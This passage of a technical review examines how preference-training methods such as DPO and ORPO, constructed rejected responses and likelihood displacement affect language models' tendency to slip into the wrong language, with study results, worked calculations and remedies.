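The OLMo2 gap is also suspiciously large for code-mixed text. Suppose a program replaces eight words in a 100-word Korean answer, where each word is one token. If the other 92 words keep their probability, the loss on each foreign word must be about 58 higher than on the Korean word it replaced, making the foreign word roughly 10²⁵ times less likely. Perhaps the Korean words after each foreign one also became much less likely, or the answers were much shorter. The comparison may instead have used the HC3 answers that are entirely in English, which would fit the paper's other description of that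 set. In that case, the gap would show only that training a model against English answers makes English answers improbable.

DPO did worse than both other methods. It helped OLMo2 a good deal, from 0.5% to 52.1% at the highest temperature, but did nothing for SmolLM2 at 0.7. It would be tempting to conclude that DPO is the wrong loss for this job, but the runs differed in too many ways:

| | ORPO | DPO |
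|---|---|---|
| Optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) | AdamW | RMSprop |
| Triples per step | 128 | 64 |
| Steps | 223 | 467 |

Lee and colleagues don't report learning rates, which can determine whether a DPO run works at all. The original DPO recipe would include an SFT stage on the Korean answers before DPO, but they don't mention one. If there was none, only ORPO trained the model directly on good Korean answers. They describe the conditions as identical, but they also list the lack of an explanation for ORPO's lead as a limitation.

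After DPO, 94.4% of OLMo2's responses at 1.2 had a WPR above 0.9, but only 52.1% had an LPR above 0.9. Most responses were therefore almost entirely Korean, but many still had stray foreign words in some sentences. A model trained to avoid whole answers in English might well end up like this, since its rejected responses never included a Korean sentence with a stray foreign word. However, too little training would produce the same pattern, and the original model had produced far more stray words.

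None of this tests token injection. The ORPO run processed 223 × 128 = 28,544 triples, or three passes over about 9,500. That is consistent with the OIG set, whose rejected responses are entirely in English, and is too few to include KoAlpaca as well. Choo and colleagues still describe the rejected responses in this experiment as code-mixed, and a reader of the abstract could easily assume the same. A fair test would train three models on the same Korean answers, one with SFT alone, one with English rejected responses and one with token-injected ones, using the same optimizer and learning rate, and then compare the stray words that remain in their output.

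In their July 2025 student research workshop paper, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one setting of ORPO's penalty and worked mainly with Korean data. With a larger penalty, ORPO might do clearly better or worse than SFT.

### Transcripts of mixed speech

Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence from speech recognition that DPO can work with translations as the rejected responses. They wanted models to keep a speaker's mixture of English and Mandarin, so they trained three audio models to prefer correct transcripts to fully or partly translated ones, using 100,766 pairs from about 567 hours of speech.

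The metric is the mixed error rate, which counts mistakes by the character in Chinese and by the word in English, then divides them by the length of the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the model adds enough text. Two of the four test sets come from SEAME, a collection of conversations recorded in Singapore and Malaysia that was not used in training. The other two are held-out portions of the training sources.

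| Model | SEAME, dev_man | SEAME, dev_sge | CS-Dialogue | EMILIA (joined clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2-3B | 25.8 → 25.6 | 32.4 → 31.8 | 25.4 → 22.6 | 32.0 → 30.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal-instruct | 52.0 → 46.6 | 70.0 → 61.1 | 49.6 → 10.7 | 71.0 → 7.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct | 72.9 → 58.3 | 95.1 → 85.5 | 38.9 → 31.4 | 44.7 → 42.1 |

The error rate fell in all twelve comparisons. The largest drop, from 71.0% to 7.4%, was on recordings made by joining English and Chinese clips, which is how Nguyen and colleagues made most of the training data. On real conversations from SEAME, the same model's error rate fell by only about a tenth, which suggests that much of what it learned is specific to recordings like those in its training set.

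The study has no SFT baseline, so we can't tell how much the models would have gained from the 100,766 correct transcripts alone, an obvious question after the Korean results. MERaLiON's results give a hint, because its developers had already used a lot of code-switched speech in SFT. Before DPO, it made fewer errors on SEAME than the other two models did after DPO, and DPO then improved it by 2% or less. However, the three models also differ in many other ways.

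DPO was also hard to get right. When Nguyen and colleagues trained all of Qwen2-Audio's parameters, every configuration they tried led to repetitive and invented text. They got usable results by switching to LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They also tuned $\beta$ separately for each model, choosing values from 0.05 to 0.5.

The rejected responses imitated only translation errors, but Nguyen and colleagues report that training also reduced two other failures, omitting one language and repeating or inventing text. If this held generally, people who construct rejected responses could worry less about matching every error a model makes.

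The evidence for this is thin. Nguyen and colleagues inspected outputs by hand and print one corrected example of each failure, but they don't count the failures before and after training. Repetition is also a better test than omission, which was present to some extent in the rejected responses, because a transcript translated entirely into Chinese loses its English just as one that skips the English does.

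The error rates can't show whether the models stopped using the wrong language, because they combine all kinds of failure and are heavily affected by repetition. In the example where a model wrote "ah month" about 250 times, the correct transcript has six Chinese characters and two English words. The 500 extra words add about as many errors as 60 transcripts of that length that are entirely wrong. The average could therefore fall a long way because the model stopped repeating itself in a few transcripts, even if it still translated as often as before.

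For Phi-4 on the joined clips, the overall error rate of 7.4% supports part of the claim. It leaves little room for failures of any kind, including the translation and severe repetition that Nguyen and colleagues say were common in the original model's output. The same can't be inferred for Qwen2-Audio on SEAME, where the error rate was still 58% or more after training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model which learns to preserve the mixture of languages also generates text more stably. It is at least as likely that training on accurate transcripts had this effect, since none of them contains long repetitions such as "ah month" 250 times.

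### What model developers have tried

DPO has also worked in a setting closer to ordinary text generation, though most of the rejected responses there were not constructed. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2025) used it to train GaMS-9B, a Slovene model, to translate long English articles. GaMS-9B and another model, EuroLLM-9B, translated the same texts. When only one translation was in Slovene, it became the chosen response and the other was rejected. Such pairs made up 22% of the roughly 35,000 preference pairs.

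On unseen articles, DPO reduced translations in the wrong language from 9.5% to 0.6%, a much better result than it achieved for SmolLM2. This shows that DPO can correct the choice of language, but not which training pairs were responsible. In more than half of the pairs, both translations were acceptable but an automatic quality score preferred one, and Vajda and colleagues did not train a model without the language pairs.

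They did construct one kind of rejection, used in another 20% of the pairs, by having a program put an unwanted heading such as "Slovenski prevod:" ("Slovene translation:") in front of a good translation. This resembles token injection, except that the extra words always come at the start and imitate a mistake the models really made. The paper's error table covers only wrong languages and truncated translations, so it doesn't show whether the headings disappeared.

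A search of model reports from 2026 found no developer who describes training a chat model against token-injected or translated answers. The closest case is *Dicta-LM 3.0*, whose developers used a temporary language instruction to make preference pairs for a model that drifted into the language of its search results. These pairs and a set about the model's own name made up a few thousand of the 260,000 preference pairs. The developers trained the reasoning versions on only these two sets, for 30 steps. The report gives scores for translation, summarisation, trivia and other skills, but not the rate of language drift before or after this training. Developers often say little about their preference data, so others may use constructed rejections without mentioning it.

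Developers can evidently reduce stray words a great deal. *Shisa V2.1*, Shisa.AI's announcement of its Japanese models, compares each model with the one it started from. The rate of what the company calls cross-lingual token leakage fell from 11.48% to 0.24% in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.90% to 0.36% in a 70-billion-parameter model. The training combined SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning and model merging, using mostly new or revised data. Any of these could have caused the drop, and the announcement doesn't mention constructed rejections.

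Later training can also undo such an improvement. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) followed one model through successive stages of tuning, using 637 prompts unrelated to safety. After a stage that trained the model's style, 4.87% of responses contained stray characters from scripts other than Korean and Latin. A safety stage then raised the share to 20.72%, entirely through fragments of simplified Chinese, while the share of responses with stray Latin letters hardly changed. A further stage, meant to make the model more compliant, reduced the Chinese characters from 30.74 to 5.35 per 10,000, close to the 5.08 measured before the safety stage. Lee and colleagues tested their models straight after training, so their results don't show whether clean Korean would survive further tuning for another purpose.

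## What does training change when the two answers share most of their words?

A rejected response made by inserting foreign tokens into a good answer may share 95% of its words with that answer. DPO and ORPO score each response as a whole, so lowering the rejected response's score can also lower the probability of the correct words in it. Whether a shared word becomes less likely depends mainly on whether it comes before or after the first foreign word.

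### Before and after the first foreign word

Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of a response, and so does the quantity that DPO compares:

$$r(y)=r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the amount by which the log-probability of token number $t$ has moved from its value under the reference model.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) use this form in *GAW-PO* to point out that DPO weights every token of the rejected response equally, whether or not the token is at fault.

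In the earlier snack example, the chosen response is "take enough snacks and water" and the rejected one is "take enough 간식 and water". Each word counts as one token here.

| Words | Preceding text in the two responses | Direct effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "take enough" | The same | None |
| "snacks" or "간식" | The same | Raises "snacks", lowers "간식" |
| "and water" | Different | Raises the words after "snacks", lowers them after "간식" |

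The probability of a token depends only on the text before it, so "Take enough" adds the same amount to both sums. DPO subtracts one sum from the other. Throughout training, the two words therefore cancel out of the loss and its gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters.

The two responses are identical before the third word, so the model computes the same scores for the next token in both cases, one for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. The gradient therefore raises the score of "snacks", lowers the score of "간식" by the same amount, and has no direct effect on the score of any other word, as the builder intended.

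Both responses contain "and water", but the model predicts it from different preceding text. If the model's internal state is nearly the same after "snacks" as after "간식", the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel. Otherwise they can be very unequal. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the model gives "water" a probability of 0.95 in the clean sentence and 0.6 in the damaged one, the upward push has size 0.1 and the downward push 0.8. The same parameters produce both predictions, so some of the downward push may carry over to the clean sentence.

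Choo and colleagues object that a loss on the whole response also suppresses the correct words in it. This objection therefore applies to the correct words after the first foreign one, which are most of the correct words when the injection is random. If a program replaces four words at random in a 20-word answer, on average about three correct words come before the first foreign word and 13 come after it.

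Training also makes those 13 Korean words less likely after a foreign word. As a result, a model that still sometimes produces a foreign word could become less likely to return to Korean afterwards. A rejected response entirely in English should have the opposite effect, because training on it makes English words less likely after other English words. This is a prediction from the gradient, and the Korean experiments can't test it because they used English rejected responses.

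### A worked example with DPO

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the foreign word by 20 nats (natural-log units) and changes nothing else. This divides the word's probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and raises the margin, $\beta[r(y_w)-r(y_l)]$, to 2. The loss falls to 0.127 and the weight to 0.12, so this pair will have little further influence on the model.

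The pair is nearly solved, but the chosen response is no more likely than before. Lowering the foreign word's probability could hardly have made it much more likely. If the foreign word started with a probability of 0.001, the other words at that position could gain at most 0.001 in total.

Many other changes give the same loss:

| Change | Chosen response, nats | Rejected response, nats | Margin | Loss |
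|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| One foreign word falls by 20 | 0 | −20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Eight foreign words fall by 2.5 each | 0 | −20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 100 correct words after a foreign one fall by 0.2 each | 0 | −20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both responses fall | −10 | −30 | 2 | 0.127 |

With eight foreign words, each needs to become only about 12 times less likely. In the fourth case, the foreign word keeps its original probability, and 100 correct words in the damaged text each become 18% less likely. Real training would mix these changes. An improbable foreign word gets the largest push of any single token, but in a long answer the correct words after it can together get a larger one. A low DPO loss on token-injected pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has unlearned the foreign words.

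The loss also depends much more on the rejected response than on the chosen one, because the log-probability of a response can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) illustrate the imbalance with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 0.9, the most possible while the other stays at 0.1, widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.8 nats, whereas lowering the rejected response to 0.001 widens it by 4.6. They point out that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one.

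### The same exercise with ORPO

In ORPO, the SFT term outweighs the penalty, and the imbalance grows as the gap in probability between the two responses widens. If the average log-probability per token is −1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the odds ratio is about 11. The penalty is then 0.086, or 0.009 after multiplying by $\lambda = 0.1$, while the SFT loss is 1. The gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of 1.01 and lowers the rejected one's with a weight of 0.009.

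This may be why ORPO did no better than SFT in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, who used the same coefficient. Hong and colleagues observed ORPO lowering the probability of rejected responses while raising that of chosen ones about as much as SFT does, but in that run they set $\lambda$ to 1, ten times as high.

The values of −1 and −3 assume that the Korean answer is already more likely under the model, which may be wrong. The rejected responses were in fluent English, and both models had probably been trained on far more English than Korean. If the two averages are swapped, the penalty is 2.49, or 0.25 after multiplying by the coefficient, compared with an SFT loss of 3. The weight on lowering the rejected response rises to 0.145, about 17 times its earlier value, but the weight on raising the chosen response is still larger, at 1.10. The penalty would matter most at the start of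 training and fade as the Korean answers became more likely.

For token-injected pairs, ORPO averages log-probability over all the tokens, so the injected token has little effect. If a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −1 per token, replacing one token with a foreign one at −15 only lowers the average to −1.14, assuming the other tokens don't change. ORPO then raises the chosen response with a weight of 1.07 and lowers the rejected one with a weight of 0.07. A correct word before the foreign one is pushed in both directions and rises almost exactly as it would under SFT, whereas DPO doesn't push it either way. To bring the average down to −3, the foreign word alone would have to fall by another 186 nats. ORPO is therefore unlikely to harm the shared words much, but at this setting it also does little to suppress the foreign one.

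### When the good answer also becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases like the one in the last row of the DPO table, where the loss improves but the chosen responses become less likely. The lost probability has to go to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones and catastrophic if they are much worse. In language training, a shift to a different Korean wording would be benign, while a shift to an answer in Chinese would be catastrophic.

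Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive when this happens. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small DPO step on one pair changes them by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

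where $C$ is a positive number. The squared length $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is what the chosen response gains from its own upward push. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way, is what it loses to the downward push on the rejected response. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, the chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of $C$. Both become less likely and the gap between them grows by 3.

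In simplified models, Yuan and colleagues prove that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens, even though the products for individual tokens can be small or negative. They also found that the rejected gradient was often longer than the chosen one, the condition under which the probabilities of both responses can fall. Code-mixed pairs probably meet this condition, because foreign words and the words after them are improbable, and improbable tokens have large gradients. The step can also change the probability of the words before the first foreign one, even though those words don't influence its direction.

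How training changes a response's probability also depends on the other pairs in the dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. After one step on a whole batch, however, many of the chosen responses had become less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between the responses. Token-injected pairs could interfere with each other in a similar way, because the same common Korean words occur in thousands of rejected responses.

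### Similar wording or similar internal states?

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) observed in *Smaug* that DPO lowered the probability of chosen responses when the edit distance between the chosen and rejected responses was small, meaning a few insertions, deletions or replacements would turn one into the other. If edit distance is the cause, token-injected pairs are close to the worst possible data for DPO.

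Razin and colleagues argue that how similarly the model represents two responses internally matters more than how similar their wording is. In one experiment, they used prompts that contain a statement and ask for agreement or disagreement. They trained on one prompt at a time, and each response was a single token, so the preferred and rejected responses shared no text. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

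In their explanation, the network computes a vector called the hidden embedding from the text so far, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Training on the pair moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the vectors of "No" and "Never". Whatever the two vectors share, presumably including negation, cancels out in the subtraction, so the tokens whose scores rise most are those whose vectors point along the remaining difference.

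The same cancellation might help in language training. A word and its translation share a meaning but differ in language, so the difference between their vectors may point mainly towards one language and away from the other. Training would then favour Korean words in general, though not necessarily the right word. This is conjecture, but it fits an observation by Choo and colleagues. Their method adjusts only the most likely tokens at the point where a model switches to the wrong language, yet other wrong-language tokens also became less likely. They suspect that suppressing a few tokens of a language makes the parts of the model that produce that language less active.

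For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. The theorem behind the score assumes that training can change hidden embeddings freely, and the score also simplifies the theorem by setting all the coefficients to one. The score is therefore a rule of thumb derived from a proof, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts displacement in practice.

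To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers, by CHES score and trained models with DPO on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a set's scores, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, without exception, and in the sets with the lowest scores it rose. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every set, and the few declines were small.

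This is good evidence that CHES is the better predictor for ordinary preference data, but it doesn't show that token-injected pairs are safe. The answers in UltraFeedback come from different language models responding to the same prompt, so few pairs are likely to be copies that differ by a foreign word or two. Earlier theory dealt with simple cases, including pairs that differ in a single token, which is close to what injection produces.

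Inserting foreign words also appears riskier than replacing words with them, judging by CHES. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive in Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected response tends to have a higher score. As a crude example, suppose every such product equals 1. A 20-word answer with four words replaced then scores 20 × 20 − 20 × 20 = 0. With four words inserted, it scores 20 × 24 − 20 × 20 = 80.

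The same paper's most serious case of displacement involves safety. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to make refusals more likely. The refusal rate instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and that probability moved to harmful answers. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores.

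A Korean answer paired with a mostly Korean one resembles a pair of refusals, while a Korean answer paired with an English one resembles a refusal paired with a harmful answer. If this analogy holds, whole-answer pairs are the safer choice. The analogy is imperfect because a translation has the same meaning as the original, so their hidden embeddings might be more similar than their words suggest. Measuring the CHES scores of both kinds of pair would take one pass through the data and no training.

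### Remedies

Researchers have tested several ways to limit displacement, though on general preference data rather than code-mixed pairs. The simplest is to train with the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the chosen response. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusal rates. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the rates further than the SFT term did.

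The SFT term can easily outweigh the DPO term. Cho and colleagues show that the total weight on raising the chosen response is the SFT coefficient plus $\beta$ times the pair's weight. With a commonly used SFT coefficient of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and only 0.012 once the foreign word's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats. The chosen response then changes almost as it would under SFT alone, much as it does with ORPO.

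Pal and colleagues proposed a penalty that applies only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. This would discourage the last case in the DPO table, but it would do nothing when a single foreign word's log-probability falls by 20 nats and the chosen response's probability stays the same. Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the loss can gain from the rejected response, by replacing its probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the current and reference models. With equal parts of each, lowering the rejected response's probability, even to zero, widens the gap by at most 0.69 nats. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response then keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step.

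*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95. The paper proves that if the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses point the same way on average, one step with this change leaves the chosen responses more probable than a DPO step would, though it can narrow the gap between the two. In Llama 3 8B, the gradients pointed the same way for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. After training with a factor of 0.95, the average probability per token of the chosen test responses was 0.22, against 0.05 after DPO (perplexities of 4.5 and 19.0). But the model scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, a conversation test rated by GPT-4o, with 6.44 against 6.51 for DPO. With a factor of 0.9, the score was 6.74.

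In a code-mixed pair, this factor would also keep the upward and downward pushes on the shared opening words from cancelling exactly. At 0.95, training would push the probability of each of these words up slightly, with 5% of the weight of the chosen response. A factor above 1 would push it down. When Yang and colleagues tried 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the theory behind DPO, this penalty is lowest for a response that has 37% of its reference probability. Their version, SquaredPO, puts the minimum at 100%, so in practice $\beta$ grows for any response that becomes less likely. They prove that a minimum at 100% or above is necessary to rule out displacement in a related problem, but not that it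 is sufficient.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, chosen responses became less likely with both SquaredPO and DPO, but the drop was smaller with SquaredPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass over the data, 99.63% kept falling in likelihood in all three later passes with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the SquaredPO model's. After one pass, the two methods performed about equally well, so for a small set of corrupted answers, stopping early might be as useful as changing the loss.

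*GAW-PO* acts directly on the shared words. Dutulescu and colleagues compare the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses, and weaken the penalty most where the two point the same way. They give each rejected token a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, compared with 1 in DPO, so the method also weakens the penalty overall. After training on about 209,000 English preference pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.97 points higher with this method than with DPO across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering.

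Someone who builds token-injected pairs wouldn't need to estimate these weights, because the program that inserts the foreign words can record their positions. It could give each foreign token a weight of 1 and every other token in the rejected response a weight of 0. DPO would then no longer directly lower the probability of the correct words after a foreign one, because doing so wouldn't reduce its loss.

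## How do injected errors differ from the language slips models really make?

A model usually slips into the wrong language at a point where several next tokens are plausible, and it may stay in that language for the rest of the answer. Random injection puts foreign words anywhere in the text, and the right language resumes after each one. Researchers have measured parts of this contrast, but apparently not how probable the injected words are under the model, which is the part that matters most for training.

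### What real slips look like

Marchisio and colleagues give an example of each main kind of slip. Asked in Japanese for an article about rowing exercise, Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote it entirely in English. Mixtral 8x7B began a list in Chinese of everyday uses of oil, switched to German mid-sentence with "verschiedenen Kochtechniken" ("various cooking techniques") and continued in German. While explaining digital citizenship to Korean schoolchildren, Command R wrote 우리 would 안전한 웹사이트만 방문하고 (roughly "we would visit only safe websites"), then continued in Korean.

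In that last example, "would" comes right after "we", as it does in English, and the Korean marker 는, which follows 우리 elsewhere in the answer, is missing. Korean expresses "would" through verb endings, so a program that translates Korean words one at a time is unlikely to produce this error.

Models write tokens, so they can also switch inside a word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, give the example yard에, an English noun with the Korean particle for "into". (They use it in a prompt that explains the problem, and don't specify whether a model wrote it.)

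A rough calculation from the results of Choo and colleagues suggests that the length of the foreign stretch varies greatly. If all responses are about equally long, dividing the share of wrong-language words by the share of responses that contain any gives the share of such words in an affected response. The figures are averages for four models before any extra training, with English counted as a wrong language.

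| Test | Affected responses | Wrong words, all responses | Wrong words, affected responses (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the target language | 16.5% | 0.35% | 2% |
| English prompts asking for another language | 56.1% | 22.0% | 39% |
| Exam questions in the target language | 56.3% | 41.7% | 74% |

The first row looks like stray words, and the other two look like long passages or whole answers in English. When Choo and colleagues treat English as neutral, the same calculation gives 2.4% across all their tests, so other languages seem to intrude mostly as isolated words. Eight foreign words injected into a 100-word answer make up 8% of it, which is denser than typical stray words and much sparser than a real switch to English.

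### When models slip

Raising the temperature increases stray English words more than whole lines in the wrong language. When Marchisio and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 for Command R, the share of responses with a stray English word rose from 2.8% to 13.5%, while the share with a line in the wrong language rose from 1.2% to 3.2%.

Complex prompts also make slips more likely. When asked in English to reply in another language, GPT-4o passed the line-level test on 97.6% of prompts from real ChatGPT conversations but 82.1% of complex prompts written by annotators. The complex prompts were much longer, but length had no clear effect among them. The wording of the request mattered for Command R, which passed 86.7% of the time when a separate instruction such as "Reply in French" came first, and 69.0% when the task itself named the language, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

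Ordinary preference tuning can produce some of the errors that corrupted answers are meant to prevent. Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Command R on English data only, first with SFT and then with preference tuning, and the share of responses free of stray English words fell from 98.7% to 90.9%. With multilingual data in both stages, the share was 95.5% after SFT and 93.4% after preference tuning.

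English slips in most often, but other languages do too, like the German in the Chinese answer. Zhang and colleagues had 14 commercial models from 2025 translate English sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters. Every model produced Latin letters more often than Chinese or Japanese characters. For GPT-5-Chat, Latin letters appeared in 0.67% of responses and Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57%. Copying from the English source may explain some of the Latin letters, but not the Chinese characters.

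### The confusion point

Marchisio and colleagues define a confusion point as the position of the first token in a wrong language. They found nine in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts, and all nine were switches to English. Each token was sampled from the nucleus, here the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold 75% of the probability. The nucleus contained an average of 3.6 tokens at confusion points, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, was also higher at confusion points, at 1.23 compared with 0.36.

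Nine points is a small sample, and part of the difference follows from the method, since a slip can't occur where the only token in the nucleus is Chinese. Still, answers with and without slips had nearly the same average entropy, so the uncertainty seems to be local to the slip.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, replaced only the token at the confusion point in Llama 3 8B's answers with the token that a multilingual version of the model produced for the same prompt. The share of answers with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over 15 languages. Russian improved from 28.0% to 78.6%, but Korean only from 23.0% to 45.0%.

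Most of these slips were probably whole answers in English. Before the replacement, 36.5% of answers were entirely in the right language, and only slightly more of all lines were (39.9%), so the failed answers could have had only a few lines in the right language. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the first token can set the language of everything after it, and is weaker evidence about single-word slips, such as "would" in a Korean sentence.

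Nie and colleagues then used TunedLens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. They examined the ten most likely tokens at each layer for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated whether or not a slip followed. In the last few layers, the correct language overtook English when the answer stayed in that language, but English stayed ahead before a slip. The final layer has to favour English if the model outputs an English token, so the informative finding is that the two cases diverge only in the last few layers.

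*Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev, 2025) also finds language information in the last layers. In two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, one number computed from the final layer was enough to tell two languages apart with 96% to 100% accuracy.

Nie and colleagues set 100 neurons to zero to test whether late layers cause the slips. They chose the neurons whose contribution to the wrong token had shrunk most in the multilingual version of the model. The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8% on average, with little change in two tests of general ability. Zeroing the neurons that most often appeared important had no effect. The multilingual model scored at least 93.8% in every language, and the edited model reached that level in only two of 14, although Nie and colleagues describe the result as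 on par with multilingual tuning for most languages.

### The Language Confusion Gate

Zhang and colleagues examined the candidate tokens at confusion points in Qwen3-8B, using the same translation task. The wrong-language token was the most likely candidate 56.74% of the time, which explains why always picking the most likely token reduced the share of responses with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. But a token in the right language was among the top three candidates 99.29% of the time. A real slip therefore usually happens because the model misranks a few strong candidates, at least in translation, where the source sentence narrows the choice.

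They trace part of the misranking to the length, or norm, of the vectors that represent tokens in the output layer. A token's score before softmax is

$$\text{logit}_i=\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert\cos(h,e_i)$$

where $h$ is the hidden embedding and $e_i$ the token's own vector. A long vector raises the score of a token that points in a worse direction. Suppose $\lVert h\rVert$ is 50, a Korean token has norm 1.0 and cosine 0.40, and an English one has norm 1.2 and cosine 0.36. The scores are 20 and 21.6, so the English token is about five times as likely. Dividing each score by the token's norm gives 20 and 18, and the Korean token becomes about seven times as likely.

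In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the 5% of the vocabulary with the largest norms, compared with 4.61% of Latin tokens and 0.14% of tokens from other scripts. But norms account for only some of the errors, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Latin letters intruded more often than Chinese or Japanese characters in this model, despite their smaller norms. GPT-OSS had no Chinese or Japanese tokens in its top 5% and still wrote such characters in 0.38% of its answers to programming problems.

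Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the Language Confusion Gate, is a small two-layer network that takes the hidden embedding as input at each step and predicts which families of tokens may come next. The four families are Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else. To train the gate, they divided the frozen model's scores by the norms and marked a family as allowed if any of its tokens remained among the top candidates. They used about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages.

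When the model writes, the gate blocks tokens from families it has ruled out, but it never blocks symbols, the "everything else" family, or the family of the preceding word. It also blocks nothing if none of the model's likely candidates come from the families the gate predicts. Korean and Ukrainian both belong to "everything else", so the gate couldn't have stopped the Ukrainian words that Choo and colleagues found in a Korean answer.

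The table gives the percentage of translations with characters from an unintended script, without and with the gate.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese | Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1 | 12.1 → 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.4 |

Translation quality, measured by BLEU, didn't fall in any of the four. A gate trained without dividing by the norms left Latin letters in 6.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations, so the adjustment matters. But the gate overcorrected on sentences whose reference translations do contain Latin letters, reducing the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with such letters from 46.3% to 25.9%, compared with 38.4% for the references. It allowed 86.7% of the English words that human annotators had judged natural.

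Zhang and colleagues also compared the gate with ORPO, which they trained on synthetic rejected responses modelled on those of Lee and colleagues. ORPO did about as well as the gate on Llama 3.1 8B but much worse on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama and from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen. A mismatch between synthetic and real errors could explain the weak result on Qwen3-8B, but so could the training settings, which the paper doesn't describe.

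### A natural and an injected error side by side

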